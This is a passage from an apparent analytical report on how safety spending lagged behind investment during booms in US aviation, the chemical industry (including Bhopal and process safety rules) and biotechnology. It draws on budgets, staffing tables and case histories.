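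At hearings in 1936, which Time covered, Senate investigator Charles Dolan said the Bureau had "economized to a hazardous extent". A former head of airway maintenance described lights that meant danger at one field and safety at another. TWA's president said the Kansas City radio beam had been off while Cutting's plane was flying through fog overhead. Eugene Vidal, the Bureau's director, conceded that beacons and lights were inadequate but denied that his inspectors were negligent.

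Neither side was neutral about the crash, since the Bureau was judging an accident that its own equipment might have caused and TWA was answering a report that blamed TWA. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Safety in the air* (1936) found against the Bureau and blamed faulty navigation aids. The case that the Bureau was short of money doesn't depend on who was right about the beam, because Vidal himself admitted that the equipment was inadequate. In a later report, the Bureau of Air Commerce said it had so much safety and planning work, compared with its resources, that it expected progress only on some of the most urgent items. Its staff had also known for years that many of their regulations might not stand up in court, but were too busy with routine work to rewrite them.

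Funding increased after further crashes. Time's *Crash of the Week* describes five major accidents the following December and January, after which the Department of Commerce summoned about 200 aviation leaders to Washington. In March 1937, according to the United Press Association's *Investigations in America*, the Senate committee asked for $14.5 million for air safety, including $10 million for navigation aids. That July the Bureau began a two-year, $7 million airways programme. Development had been at what the FAA's chronology calls "a virtual standstill" for several years before then.

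The Civil Aeronautics Act of June 1938 created the Civil Aeronautics Authority, with an independent board to investigate accidents. That removed the Bureau's conflict of interest. Airlines again helped bring the law about. EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic* says they approached the government partly because a 1934 law had left them under three agencies with overlapping powers. Safety was probably not their only motive. The Act required airlines to have a certificate to fly an interstate route, which protected existing airlines from new competitors. If the racing models are right, that protection may also have reduced the pressure to cut corners on safety.

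Construction then sped up. The Civil Aeronautics Journal's *1940 Airway Construction Program Completed* (1940) reported 3,432 miles of new, fully equipped airways in that year's programme and another 2,500 planned for 1941.

### Postwar traffic and a shrinking agency

The second surge began much like the first. In fiscal 1947, Congress more than doubled the appropriation for the agency, now called the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), to $122 million. In 1948 a technical commission recommended replacing the airways' 1930s equipment with modern radio beacons, instrument landing systems and radar. President Truman's administration adopted the plan in 1949, but then the Korean War took priority.

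*FAA's Silver Anniversary* (Milner and Garonzik, 1983) reports that at the end of 1952 the CAA had only one long-range radar, borrowed from the military. The following year a report by Robert Murray, a senior Commerce Department official in the new Eisenhower administration, found that the government was doing an effective job on safety. Murray and Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks repeatedly cut the CAA's budget and staff. By 1955 the agency had about as many staff as in 1947, although airline passenger traffic had doubled since 1949. The budget and staff figures support Milner and Garonzik's account, although they were writing in the FAA's own magazine for the agency's anniversary and had reason to portray its predecessor as short of money and staff.

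The shortage caused delays as well as danger. Controllers worked out each plane's position from radio reports and couldn't place it to within five miles, so they kept planes at the same altitude at least ten minutes apart. Faster planes needed longer gaps, so the system could handle fewer of them. Planes collided outside the controllers' reach. The 65 mid-air collisions in the five years before 1955 attracted little notice because they involved small planes and each killed few people.

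Meanwhile, the next wave of capability investment had started. Boeing flew the prototype of its first jet airliner in July 1954. In the fiscal year that had ended two weeks earlier, the CAA's staff had fallen to its lowest level since 1947. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*, Air Force orders for a tanker version gave Boeing enough guaranteed demand to build assembly lines. Boeing's advance orders for the airliner eventually exceeded $500 million, whereas the Commerce Department thought $5 million was ample for modernising the airways.

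Time's *The Shrinking Air* put the cost of complete airway control at $1 billion and reported that the CAA was reluctant to push for it, partly because private pilots firmly opposed it. These pilots owned all but 1,175 of the country's 59,000 civil planes and flew 70 percent of the hours. Only 9 percent of pilots had the instrument rating required to fly in fully controlled airways. Private pilots would therefore have borne much of the inconvenience of a system that mainly benefited airline passengers.

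### The Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart. Both pilots planned a detour to show their passengers the Grand Canyon. The TWA pilot asked to climb to 21,000 feet, and controllers refused because the United plane was at that altitude. He then got permission to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, which took him to 21,000 feet anyway and made him responsible for seeing and avoiding other planes. Nobody told the United pilot, and no rule required it. The planes collided in clear weather over the canyon, killing all 128 people aboard.

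The Civil Aeronautics Board concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time, and also cited inadequate facilities and a lack of air traffic control staff. The Eno Center for Transportation says that better traffic control would almost certainly have prevented the accident. That seems right, but radar alone would not have been enough. Controllers were not responsible for planes flying by sight away from the airways, so preventing the collision would also have required a different rule and enough people to apply it.

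Within weeks, Congress funded 82 long-range radars and enough radio beacons to bring the total above 900. Modernisation funding, originally $5 million, more than tripled in the first year after the collision and reached 25 times the original sum in the second. HistoryNet puts the total investment in air traffic control after the collision at nearly $250 million.

But the government had begun to change course before the collision. In the spring of 1955 Eisenhower was already wondering whether the country was ready for jets, and the survey that followed reported what Time's *The Bird Watcher* calls "appalling conditions". In February 1956 he appointed Edward Curtis, a retired general, to plan new facilities. The House held hearings on air traffic control and the coming jets just before the crash, according to an FAA chronology (2022). In fiscal 1956, which ended on the day of the collision,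 the agency's appropriation rose by 50 percent, though airport grants may account for much of that, and its staff grew by 10 percent.

The disaster therefore seems to have sped up and enlarged a recovery that had already started. Two collisions in 1958 seem to have had the same effect on the new aviation law. Curtis had proposed an independent aviation agency in May 1957, and the administration planned to send Congress a bill in January 1959. The collisions, both between airliners and military jets, killed 49 people in April 1958 and 12 in May. Members of Congress introduced bills the day after the second collision, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August 1958. The act gave a single Federal Aviation Agency, today's FAA, control of civil and military traffic and the power to write safety rules.

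### How long the two lags lasted

The table gives the agency's annual appropriations in the dollars of the time and its staff at the end of each fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation, $ million | Staff | Event during the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1927 | 0.55 | 234 | Lindbergh's flight |
| 1929 | 4.4 | 1,337 | Height of the aviation boom |
| 1932 | 10.4 | 2,407 | Last rise before the cuts |
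| 1935 | 5.5 | 2,685 | Cutting crash |
| 1936 | 5.9 | 2,133 | Airlines run the first control centres |
| 1938 | 10.9 | 2,938 | Civil Aeronautics Act |
| 1940 | 25.8 | 4,841 | Large airway building programme |
| 1947 | 121.5 | 14,884 | First full postwar year |
| 1950 | 187.1 | 18,045 | Korean War begins |
| 1954 | 115.9 | 15,067 | Low point of the cuts |
| 1956 | 197.3 | 17,110 | Grand Canyon collision |
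| 1957 | 278.4 | 21,510 | First money after the collision |
| 1958 | 406.1 | 25,805 | Two more collisions |

In the first surge, the safety appropriation peaked in fiscal 1932 and did not exceed that level until fiscal 1938, a lag of six years. Relative to passenger traffic, the lag was longer because airlines were carrying more people by then. Counting from Lindbergh's flight would make the lag eleven years, but safety spending grew very fast during the first five.

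Traffic doubled between 1949 and 1955, so 1949 is a convenient starting point for the second surge. Keeping the 1949 ratio of budget to traffic would have required about $200 million in fiscal 1955, but the CAA got $131 million. If traffic kept growing at the same pace, the budget caught up in fiscal 1957, or in 1958 after allowing for inflation or for the airport construction grants that the later totals may include. That is a lag of seven or eight years from the 1950 peak, and eleven or twelve from the start of the postwar surge.

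The agency's staffing had not caught up. It would have needed about 37,000 people in 1955 to match the 1949 ratio, and it still had fewer than 26,000 in 1958. Radar and computers might have reduced the number needed, but they were only starting to arrive.

Both lags began for reasons outside aviation, one because of the Depression and the other because of the Korean War and Eisenhower's spending cuts. This counts against the idea that a boom's own incentives always push safety spending down. But the way the government funded the airways made cuts easy. Airlines could invest as fast as their profits and lenders allowed, while the safety budget depended on Congress. Most of that budget came from general taxes, so more traffic didn't automatically increase safety funding. Eisenhower repeatedly asked for higher fuel taxes to make airway users pay a larger share of the cost, but Congress did not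 set up a fund financed by aviation taxes until 1970.

### Flying became safer anyway

Flying got safer even though government spending lagged. Dolan, the Senate investigator who accused the Bureau of dangerous cost-cutting, also testified in 1936 that air transport was five times safer than in 1927. He gave most of the credit to the airlines, which were spending heavily on safety equipment although most were losing money. The Bureau's budget therefore overstates how far total safety spending fell in the 1930s. Joseph Schwieterman, a transport expert quoted in WTOP's *The creation of the FAA* (2026), says people then accepted accidents as "a fact of life", so the public demanded less safety than it would now.

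Better aircraft probably account for much of the improvement. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, was the first plane that let airlines base their profits on passengers instead of mail, and by 1942 it made up 80 percent of the US airline fleet. Airlines bought it to make money, but it also had two engines and belonged to a new generation of all-metal planes. Safety rules also became stricter. From 1933, airline pilots had to show that they could fly by instruments alone before carrying passengers between states. From October 1934, those flying at night or over difficult terrain had to use planes that could keep flying after losing an engine. Dolan's figure combines the effects of all these changes, so it can't show how much the aircraft contributed.

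The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* gives a better indication, showing that deaths per 100 million aircraft-miles fell from 44 in 1960 to 17 in 1965 and 5 in 1970. Over that decade the FAA's appropriation stayed at about 50 cents per airline aircraft-mile, and inflation reduced what that could buy. The fall looks steeper because 1960 was unusually deadly, but the rate also dropped by two thirds between 1965 and 1970. Some of the improvement probably came from radars that Congress funded in the 1950s, and some from jets that airlines bought for their speed.

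## The chemical industry from the postwar boom to process safety law

US chemical companies paid for most of their own protection, so there is no single public budget to follow as there is in aviation. Nobody collected systematic figures on that spending for the first 25 years of the industry's postwar boom.

US plastics production grew from less than a billion pounds in 1945 to almost 20 billion in 1970, and total chemical output grew about twice as fast as manufacturing. Annual spending on new chemical plants and equipment rose from roughly $1 billion in 1947 to $3.4 billion in 1970, nearly doubling after inflation. Companies also built bigger plants to lower the cost per ton, which put more flammable and toxic material in one place.

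Chemical companies' protective spending goes to pollution control, worker health and process safety (preventing fires, explosions and sudden chemical releases). Data on this spending are decent for pollution control, sparse for worker health and almost nonexistent for process safety.

### Pollution control

The Census Bureau's survey of pollution abatement costs began in 1973, soon after Congress passed strict clean air and clean water laws. The Bureau mailed factories forms asking for investment and running costs, split between air, water and solid waste. For a cleaner production process, a factory reported only the extra cost over the process it would otherwise have bought, which required an estimate of what that other process would have cost.

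Pollution control took 7.4 percent of the chemical industry's capital spending around 1980, according to *Pollution control costs still climbing in CPI (chemical processing industry)*, and companies expected that share to rise. They planned to spend $763 million on it in 1980 and almost $1.4 billion a year from 1981 to 1983. That increase doesn't seem to have happened. *Information on Chemical Industry Safety Equipment Expenditures* (1985), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, puts abatement investment in the early 1980s at just over $395 million. The two sources may count different things, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. A recession, a new administration that disliked regulation and the completion of earlier projects could all have contributed.

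The share then recovered to about 13 percent in the early 1990s, nearly twice the average for manufacturing, as companies prepared for stricter air and waste rules. By 2005 it had fallen to roughly 8 percent. Products Finishing's *Pollution Control's a Bargain* reports that chemical manufacturers invested nearly $1.3 billion in abatement that year and spent another $5.2 billion on operating costs. The capital share therefore excludes most abatement spending. It can also fall while total spending rises, because a scrubber needs power and maintenance for years after a company buys it.

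Economists disagree about whether the survey overstates or understates costs. It may overstate them because companies arguing against new rules have a motive to report high costs, and managers may label ordinary upgrades as environmental. It may understate them because the forms don't capture managers' time and lost production well, and the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Protection* notes that the survey left out factories with fewer than 20 employees. The steel and refinery studies described earlier support opposite sides. The rise to the early 1990s is probably too large to be an artefact of the survey, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

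The later decline is harder to judge, because the annual series stopped with the 1994 data. *A Change of PACE* (2014) attributes the break to budgetary reasons. The Commerce Department's economists stopped their companion analysis at the same time, citing "more urgent priorities". The Census Bureau revived the survey for 1999 and again for 2005, when it sent a form revised for accuracy to about 20,000 plants, according to edie. Some of the apparent fall since the early 1990s may come from the new questions.

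None of these figures cover the boom's fastest years, so they can't show whether the share fell when investment surged or had been low all along. They do fit one prediction of the structural explanation, that spending recovers when incentives change. Pollution is a standard example of an externality, and abatement spending seems to have followed the laws much more closely than it followed the industry's growth.

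### Worker health

Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970. The agency's early rule on vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, shows what safety work companies had neglected. In January 1974, B.F. Goodrich disclosed that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a rare liver cancer. By then, American producers had known for about a year that the gas caused the same cancer in rats.

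That October OSHA cut the permitted exposure from 500 parts per million to 1. Manufacturers predicted that plants would close, but they met the limit within a few years by sealing their reactors and recovering the gas that used to leak out, which they could turn into plastic. A later congressional review put the cost at roughly a quarter of the forecast. As with the press guards in the first section, some of this equipment recovered part of its cost. Companies could still have installed it earlier, but they waited until the law required it.

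This is one chemical, and there is no good series for the industry's total spending on worker health.

### Process safety before Bhopal

The first major disaster of the postwar boom came in April 1947, when a ship loaded with ammonium nitrate fertiliser blew up at Texas City, Texas, and wrecked the Monsanto chemical plant beside the dock. Nearly 600 people died, but no federal law on chemical plant safety followed for more than forty years.

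Europe regulated major chemical hazards before the United States did. An explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 workers in 1974, and two years later a plant near Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin over nearby towns. In 1982 the European Community passed a directive that required operators of dangerous plants to identify their major hazards and plan for accidents. Many of the same companies operated on both sides of the Atlantic with much the same technology, which suggests that American lawmakers were not waiting for engineers to work out how to meet such requirements.

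The federal government did not know how much the American chemical industry spent on preventing such accidents. When Congress asked in 1985, GAO could offer only the pollution survey's figures for 1977 to 1983. GAO had not checked these figures, and it warned that only a fraction of the spending was related to accidental releases.

### The Bhopal disaster

A leak in India prompted the question. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, an ingredient of pesticides, at a plant in Bhopal. Union Carbide, an American company, owned just over half of the Indian subsidiary that ran the plant. The water reacted with the chemical, the tank heated up, and most of its contents escaped as gas over the city. The state government eventually confirmed 3,787 deaths. Other estimates are above 15,000.

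The plant had several defences against such a leak, and almost none of them were ready.

| Protective system | Purpose | Condition that night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refrigeration | Keep the liquid cold so that any reaction is slow | Off since June, with its coolant drained |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby since October |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Disconnected while a corroded pipe awaited replacement |
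| Water sprays | Knock gas out of the air | Working, but unable to reach the top of the vent |
| Spare tank | Take liquid from a tank in trouble | Unused, and not empty according to its gauge |

Even in perfect working order, the scrubber and the flare could not have handled the whole release, because they were designed for much smaller ones. Switching off the refrigeration saved about $70 a day, by a commonly quoted estimate. It was probably the most harmful omission, because cold liquid would have reacted far more slowly and given the operators time to respond.

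Much other evidence points to cost-cutting. The pesticide sold badly, and the plant ran at less than half capacity and lost money. Managers halved the crew on the methyl isocyanate unit from twelve to six and cut maintenance staff. In 1982 a safety team from the plant's American parent, Union Carbide, listed 61 hazards, 30 of them major. The company later said that the plant had dealt with the team's concerns before the disaster and that none of them had caused it.

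Union Carbide blamed sabotage. In 1988 Ashok Kalelkar, a consultant whose firm the company had hired, argued that a disgruntled worker had removed a pressure gauge from the tank and attached a water hose in its place. Indian investigators and many former workers favour another explanation, that the water came from pipes some distance away, which workers were washing out without first inserting a metal plate to block the water. Kalelkar cited a missing gauge, altered logs and tests suggesting that water could not have reached the tank from those pipes. No court has convicted anyone of sabotage. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former managers of causing death by negligence.

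Who let the water in matters more for blame than for the question of protective spending. Sabotage would explain the reaction, but not the condition of the refrigeration, scrubbers and flares, which exist because water or another contaminant may get into a tank by an unexpected route.

Managers at Bhopal cut protection because sales were poor, much as the US government cut its beacons in the Depression, so the disaster isn't quite the story of growth outrunning safety that it is often said to be. Little of the loss fell on those who made the cuts. In 1989 Union Carbide settled for $470 million, less than $1,000 for each of the more than half a million people injured.

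### Fifteen years of American responses

Union Carbide also made the chemical that leaked at Bhopal at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, and spent about $5 million on extra safety equipment there after the disaster. In August 1985 the Institute plant leaked a different toxic chemical and sent 135 people to hospital. The industry's engineers set up a centre for process safety that year, and Congress then passed the right-to-know law, which required companies to tell the public what hazardous chemicals they stored and released.

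The right-to-know law contained no rules on how to run a plant. Congress did not order such rules until November 1990, after explosions at two petrochemical plants near Houston killed 23 workers in October 1989 and 17 in July 1990.

| Response | Date | Years after Bhopal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right-to-know law | October 1986 | 2 |
| OSHA process safety rule | February 1992 | 7 |
| EPA risk management rule | June 1996 | 11½ |
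| Chemical Safety Board starts work | 1998 | 13 |
| Deadline to comply with EPA's rule | June 1999 | 14½ |

OSHA's rule applies to sites that hold more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals. Companies must analyse what could go wrong at these sites, write operating procedures, train workers, maintain critical equipment and investigate near misses. OSHA expected this to cost almost $900 million a year for the first five years and about $400 million a year after that. It expected the rule to prevent more than 250 deaths and 1,500 injuries a year once companies had fully complied.

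At $400 million a year, a rule that prevented 250 deaths annually would cost about $1.6 million per death avoided, far below the $10 million usually used to value a life. The estimate of 250 looks optimistic, because it is equivalent to preventing eleven explosions a year on the scale of the one in 1989. But even if the rule saved only 50 lives a year, it would cost $8 million per life, without counting the injuries and plant damage it prevented.

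These forecasts are also the closest thing to a national figure for process safety spending. Even the early forecast cost, which covered refineries and other industries as well as chemicals, was less than half of the $2 billion or more that chemical companies alone were spending to run their pollution equipment in the early 1980s.

EPA's rule extended similar duties to protect people outside the plant. Companies had to work out how far a worst-case release could reach and plan for it. The rule has been politically unstable since. EPA strengthened it in 2017, removed much of what it had added in 2019, and expanded the rule again in 2024. In February 2026, EPA proposed further changes in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the proposal would rescind several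 of the most significant 2024 additions. In August, the firm expected a final rule before the end of the year.

The lag in process safety was very long. The federal rule came 45 years after Texas City and seven years after Bhopal. Much of the delay after Bhopal was in politics and rule-writing, since Europe had already shown that such a law was workable. Nobody can say when safety's share of spending recovered, because nobody recorded it.

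### Could the industry regulate itself?

The chemical manufacturers' trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988. Members had to commit to codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. For most of its first fifteen years the programme had no outside auditors and no real penalties for members who ignored the codes.

The right-to-know law required factories to publish their toxic emissions, which made it possible to check the results of Responsible Care. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox followed about 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. Members of Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than non-members to begin with, and after joining they improved no faster, and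 by some measures more slowly.

Such a comparison is weak because companies chose whether to join. A company with growing pollution problems might join to protect its reputation, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated the programme's effect using factors that made a parent company more likely to join but should not have affected pollution at the plant in question. Plants whose owners belonged to the programme emitted 15.9 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference amounted to roughly four years of progress.

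It's not clear why joining would make a company pollute more, but membership may have reassured regulators and neighbours enough that they put less pressure on it. The estimate also depends on the chosen influences being unrelated to each plant's pollution, which is hard to prove. Still, two studies with different methods found no sign of the improvement the programme promised.

In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), industry spokesman Terry Yosie replied that the programme had changed. He said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, that members now faced a mandatory security programme with outside verification, and that a United Nations summit had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. His reply doesn't dispute the finding about the 1990s. Because both studies end before the stricter version took hold, though, they are limited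 as evidence about the present. Lenox agreed that the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but credited public pressure and more efficient production. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that found his work with Lenox had helped bring about the reform.

By contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership reduced serious accidents by about 70 percent. They applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and counted only accidents in which at least one person died or three went to hospital.

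A 70 percent reduction seems too large for a programme without inspectors. The method assumes that pressure from pollution regulators pushed companies to join but did not itself make their plants safer, and a company under that pressure might well have improved safety anyway. Still, a reduction in explosions but not emissions is what the economic models would predict from a voluntary programme, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops its production, while routine emissions mostly harm people elsewhere. This difference is some of the best evidence in this case that who bears the loss determines who gets protected.

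### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board in 1990, modeled on the board that investigates air crashes. It investigates the causes of accidents, including causes that break no rule, such as tired workers or postponed maintenance, and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone. The Board went without funding for years and opened only in 1998. In 1995 the Clinton administration had decided not to fund it, on the grounds that OSHA and EPA could do the work.

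The White House is now making the same argument for closing the Chemical Safety Board. The Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* records that the President's budget for fiscal 2027 requests no funding for it. Its current appropriation is $14 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). US chemical companies invest roughly $30 billion a year in plants and equipment, so the country spends about 5 cents on the Board for every $100 they invest.

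One good investigation can help thousands of plants. The Vindicator's *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* reports that the Board has issued more than 1,000 recommendations and now has fewer than 50 staff. The losses it tries to prevent are much larger than its budget. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that chemical accidents cost the United States $3 billion to $5 billion a year. In September 2026 the Board published its report on an explosion at a Shell plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. Hale (2026), in *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*, puts the property damage at $95 million, almost seven times the Board's annual budget.

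Companies still miss warnings that cost little to obtain. In May 2026 a chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. Ten months earlier an inspection contractor had found it "not fit for continued service", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026).

Congress has so far supported the Board more than the White House has. The first House draft for fiscal 2027 cut its budget to $8 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary*, but the full committee restored the $14 million. A stopgap law keeps most agencies at current spending levels until 11 December 2026, and as of 3 December party leaders were discussing another, according to Rosenberg and Rainey's (2026) *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown,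 Fund Military*. The Board may also lack a quorum. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reported early in the year that only two of its five seats were filled, which was too few, and both members' terms end in February 2027.

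## Biotechnology from recombinant DNA to the biodefence laboratories

Biotechnology has had several surges of investment since the 1970s, and safety fared differently in each. Geneticists restricted their own experiments before there was much money to be made from them. Gene therapy researchers in the 1990s neglected basic safety reporting while their field grew. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government helped pay for hundreds of new laboratories for handling dangerous germs, but hired few extra people to inspect them.

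### Asilomar and the first rules for genetic engineering

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In July 1974 eleven leading researchers, headed by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that inserted DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

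In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. These included physical barriers, ranging from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed room with an airlock, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on these precautions and banned some experiments. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, though many companies followed them voluntarily.

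Nobody seems to have added up what containment cost laboratories. They paid for building work, since the higher containment levels required special ventilation, safety cabinets and controlled entry. Delay may have mattered more than this expense. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss spent about a year developing a crippled strain of the bacterium *E. coli* for the riskier experiments, and other researchers found it slow-growing and awkward to use.

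The rules also affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to use the natural human gene had to fly to a British military laboratory for strict enough containment. Genentech, a new company, was the first to make it, using a gene built from chemicals, which the guidelines treated more leniently.

The strictest rules didn't last long. At Fort Detrick, a former germ warfare base, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria turned out to be far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the start of 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed only ordinary good laboratory practice. Genentech, founded two months before the guidelines came out, raised $35 million when it went public in October 1980, after much of the loosening had happened.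 The historian Susan Wright has argued that commercial competition, as well as the evidence, helped to drive the relaxation.

Safety seems to have kept pace at first, and the risk seems to have proved small later. In 1974 nobody could know how dangerous the experiments were, and the scientists took precautions anyway, so they deserve credit for more than luck. After 1979 the industry grew while containment got cheaper, and the fall in safety's share of spending looks justified.

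But Asilomar is weak evidence that safety can keep up with a boom, because the precautions came before the boom. The people who accepted the moratorium risked losing some months of research and perhaps a discovery to a rival, but hardly any of them had investors to answer to. If the mouse experiments had revealed a serious danger, NIH would have had to maintain strict rules as the industry grew, with no legal power over most of it. The experiments revealed no such danger, so we don't know how the rules would have held up.

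### Gene therapy and the death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells, usually carried by a modified virus. The first approved US trial began in 1990. In the mid-1990s NIH alone was spending about $200 million a year on the field, and by the end of the decade researchers had started roughly 400 trials.

Public oversight shrank over the same period. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which dated from the 1974 moratorium, had reviewed gene therapy trials in open meetings. In 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing it, partly because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was reviewing the same trials. The committee survived, but in 1997 it lost ten of its 25 seats and its power to approve trials. The FDA kept its own reviews confidential, so it became harder for researchers to learn from problems in each other's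 trials.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disorder, which he controlled with drugs and a low-protein diet. On 13 September 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a high dose of a modified cold virus carrying the gene he lacked. He had a violent immune reaction and died four days later. The FDA found that his ammonia level had been above the trial's limit shortly before the infusion, and that the team had not promptly reported serious liver reactions in earlier volunteers. The consent form didn't mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus.

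James Wilson, the director of the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company that paid for part of the institute's research and had rights to some of its discoveries. The arrangement, which the university had approved, gave Wilson a financial stake in the research succeeding. That doesn't prove that money caused the lapses, since researchers without such a stake also skip paperwork.

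The problem went well beyond one university. After Gelsinger's death, NIH asked researchers using the same type of virus to send in their records. They disclosed 691 serious adverse events, such as deaths and hospital stays. NIH rules required them to report these events promptly, but they had done so for only 39, less than 6 percent. Many of the events probably came from the patients' existing illnesses, and researchers had told the FDA about some of them. But prompt reporting was meant to let outside reviewers work out which events the treatment had caused, and a report takes only a few hours of somebody's time.

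Oversight tightened quickly. In January 2000 the FDA suspended the university's gene therapy trials. In March the FDA and NIH announced that sponsors would have to submit monitoring plans and that researchers would meet regularly to compare safety data. In 2005 the university and a partner hospital paid about $1 million to settle with the Justice Department, without admitting wrongdoing.

Many investors left the field, though it's hard to say how much Gelsinger's death contributed. Biotechnology shares crashed in 2000 along with internet shares, and in 2002 French doctors reported that a gene therapy for an immune disorder had given a child leukaemia. Investors returned as researchers found safer carrier viruses and got better results. Wilson's laboratory discovered some of those viruses, including the one used by AveXis, which Novartis bought for $8.7 billion in 2018. In 2019 NIH ended its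 committee's review of individual trials.

Nobody can calculate a spending lag for gene therapy because there are no figures for the share of its money that went to safety. The gap in oversight lasted about three years, from 1997, when the committee was weakened, to the new rules of 2000. The case resembles early aviation, where one operator's crash frightened away everyone's customers. Because of this danger, the airlines asked for regulation before the boom, whereas gene therapy researchers got stricter rules only after a death.

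### The biodefence boom

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Federal spending against biological weapons rose from $1.3 billion in fiscal 2001 to $5 billion in fiscal 2002, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense*. From 2004 it levelled off at around $6.5 billion a year, excluding BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs. NIH's biodefence research grew even faster, from $53 million to $1.8 billion in three years. Between 2001 and 2008, the government spent or requested about $1.9 billion to build or improve at least 20 high-containment facilities.

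Biodefence spending is also hard to classify as capability or safety. Its purpose is protective, but developing an anthrax vaccine means growing anthrax, which could escape from any laboratory that grows it. The FBI alleged in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had helped to develop an anthrax vaccine, had sent the anthrax letters. He died before he could be tried. To judge whether protection kept pace, it makes sense to count the new laboratories and research as capability investment, and only biosafety (preventing accidental exposure and release), laboratory security and inspection as protective spending.

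It's also unclear how big the boom was. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, found that only about $0.8 billion of the $6.7 billion proposed for civilian biodefence in fiscal 2014 was for biodefence alone. The other 88 percent was for programmes that also had other goals, such as preparing hospitals for disasters or studying infectious diseases in general.

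Funding to prevent people from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted separately, shows a clear lag of seven or eight years. In fiscal 2002 prevention funding nearly doubled, from $40 million to $76 million, but total spending nearly quadrupled, so prevention's share fell from 3 percent to 1.5 percent. It was still about 2 percent in 2007. The Bush administration's request for 2008 would have brought it back to 3 percent, and the Center's *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008) reported that prevention funding had more than doubled since 2007.

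Most of this money, however, went to securing weapons materials and finding peaceful work for weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union, so it is weak evidence about the safety of American laboratories.

### More laboratories, about the same number of inspectors

US laboratories use four biosafety levels. Level 3 (BSL-3) is for germs that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease, such as anthrax. These laboratories have controlled entry and air that flows inward. Level 4, for germs such as Ebola, adds protective suits or sealed cabinets and a separate building or isolated zone. Laboratories that keep select agents, which are certain especially dangerous germs and toxins, must register with the government. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) inspects most of the registered laboratories that work on human diseases.

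GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) gives the CDC's inspection budget and staff for five years of the biodefence boom. The table compares these with the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's totals for biodefence funding, excluding Project BioShield.

| Year | Federal biodefence funding, $ billion | BSL-3 laboratories registered with CDC | People CDC cleared for access | CDC inspection programme, $ million | CDC inspectors |
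| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | 6.3 | 415 | 8,335 | 14.2 | 25 |
| 2005 | 7.0 | 782 | 9,603 | 13.5 | 29 |
| 2006 | 6.7 | 1,086 | 10,134 | 13.0 | 31 |
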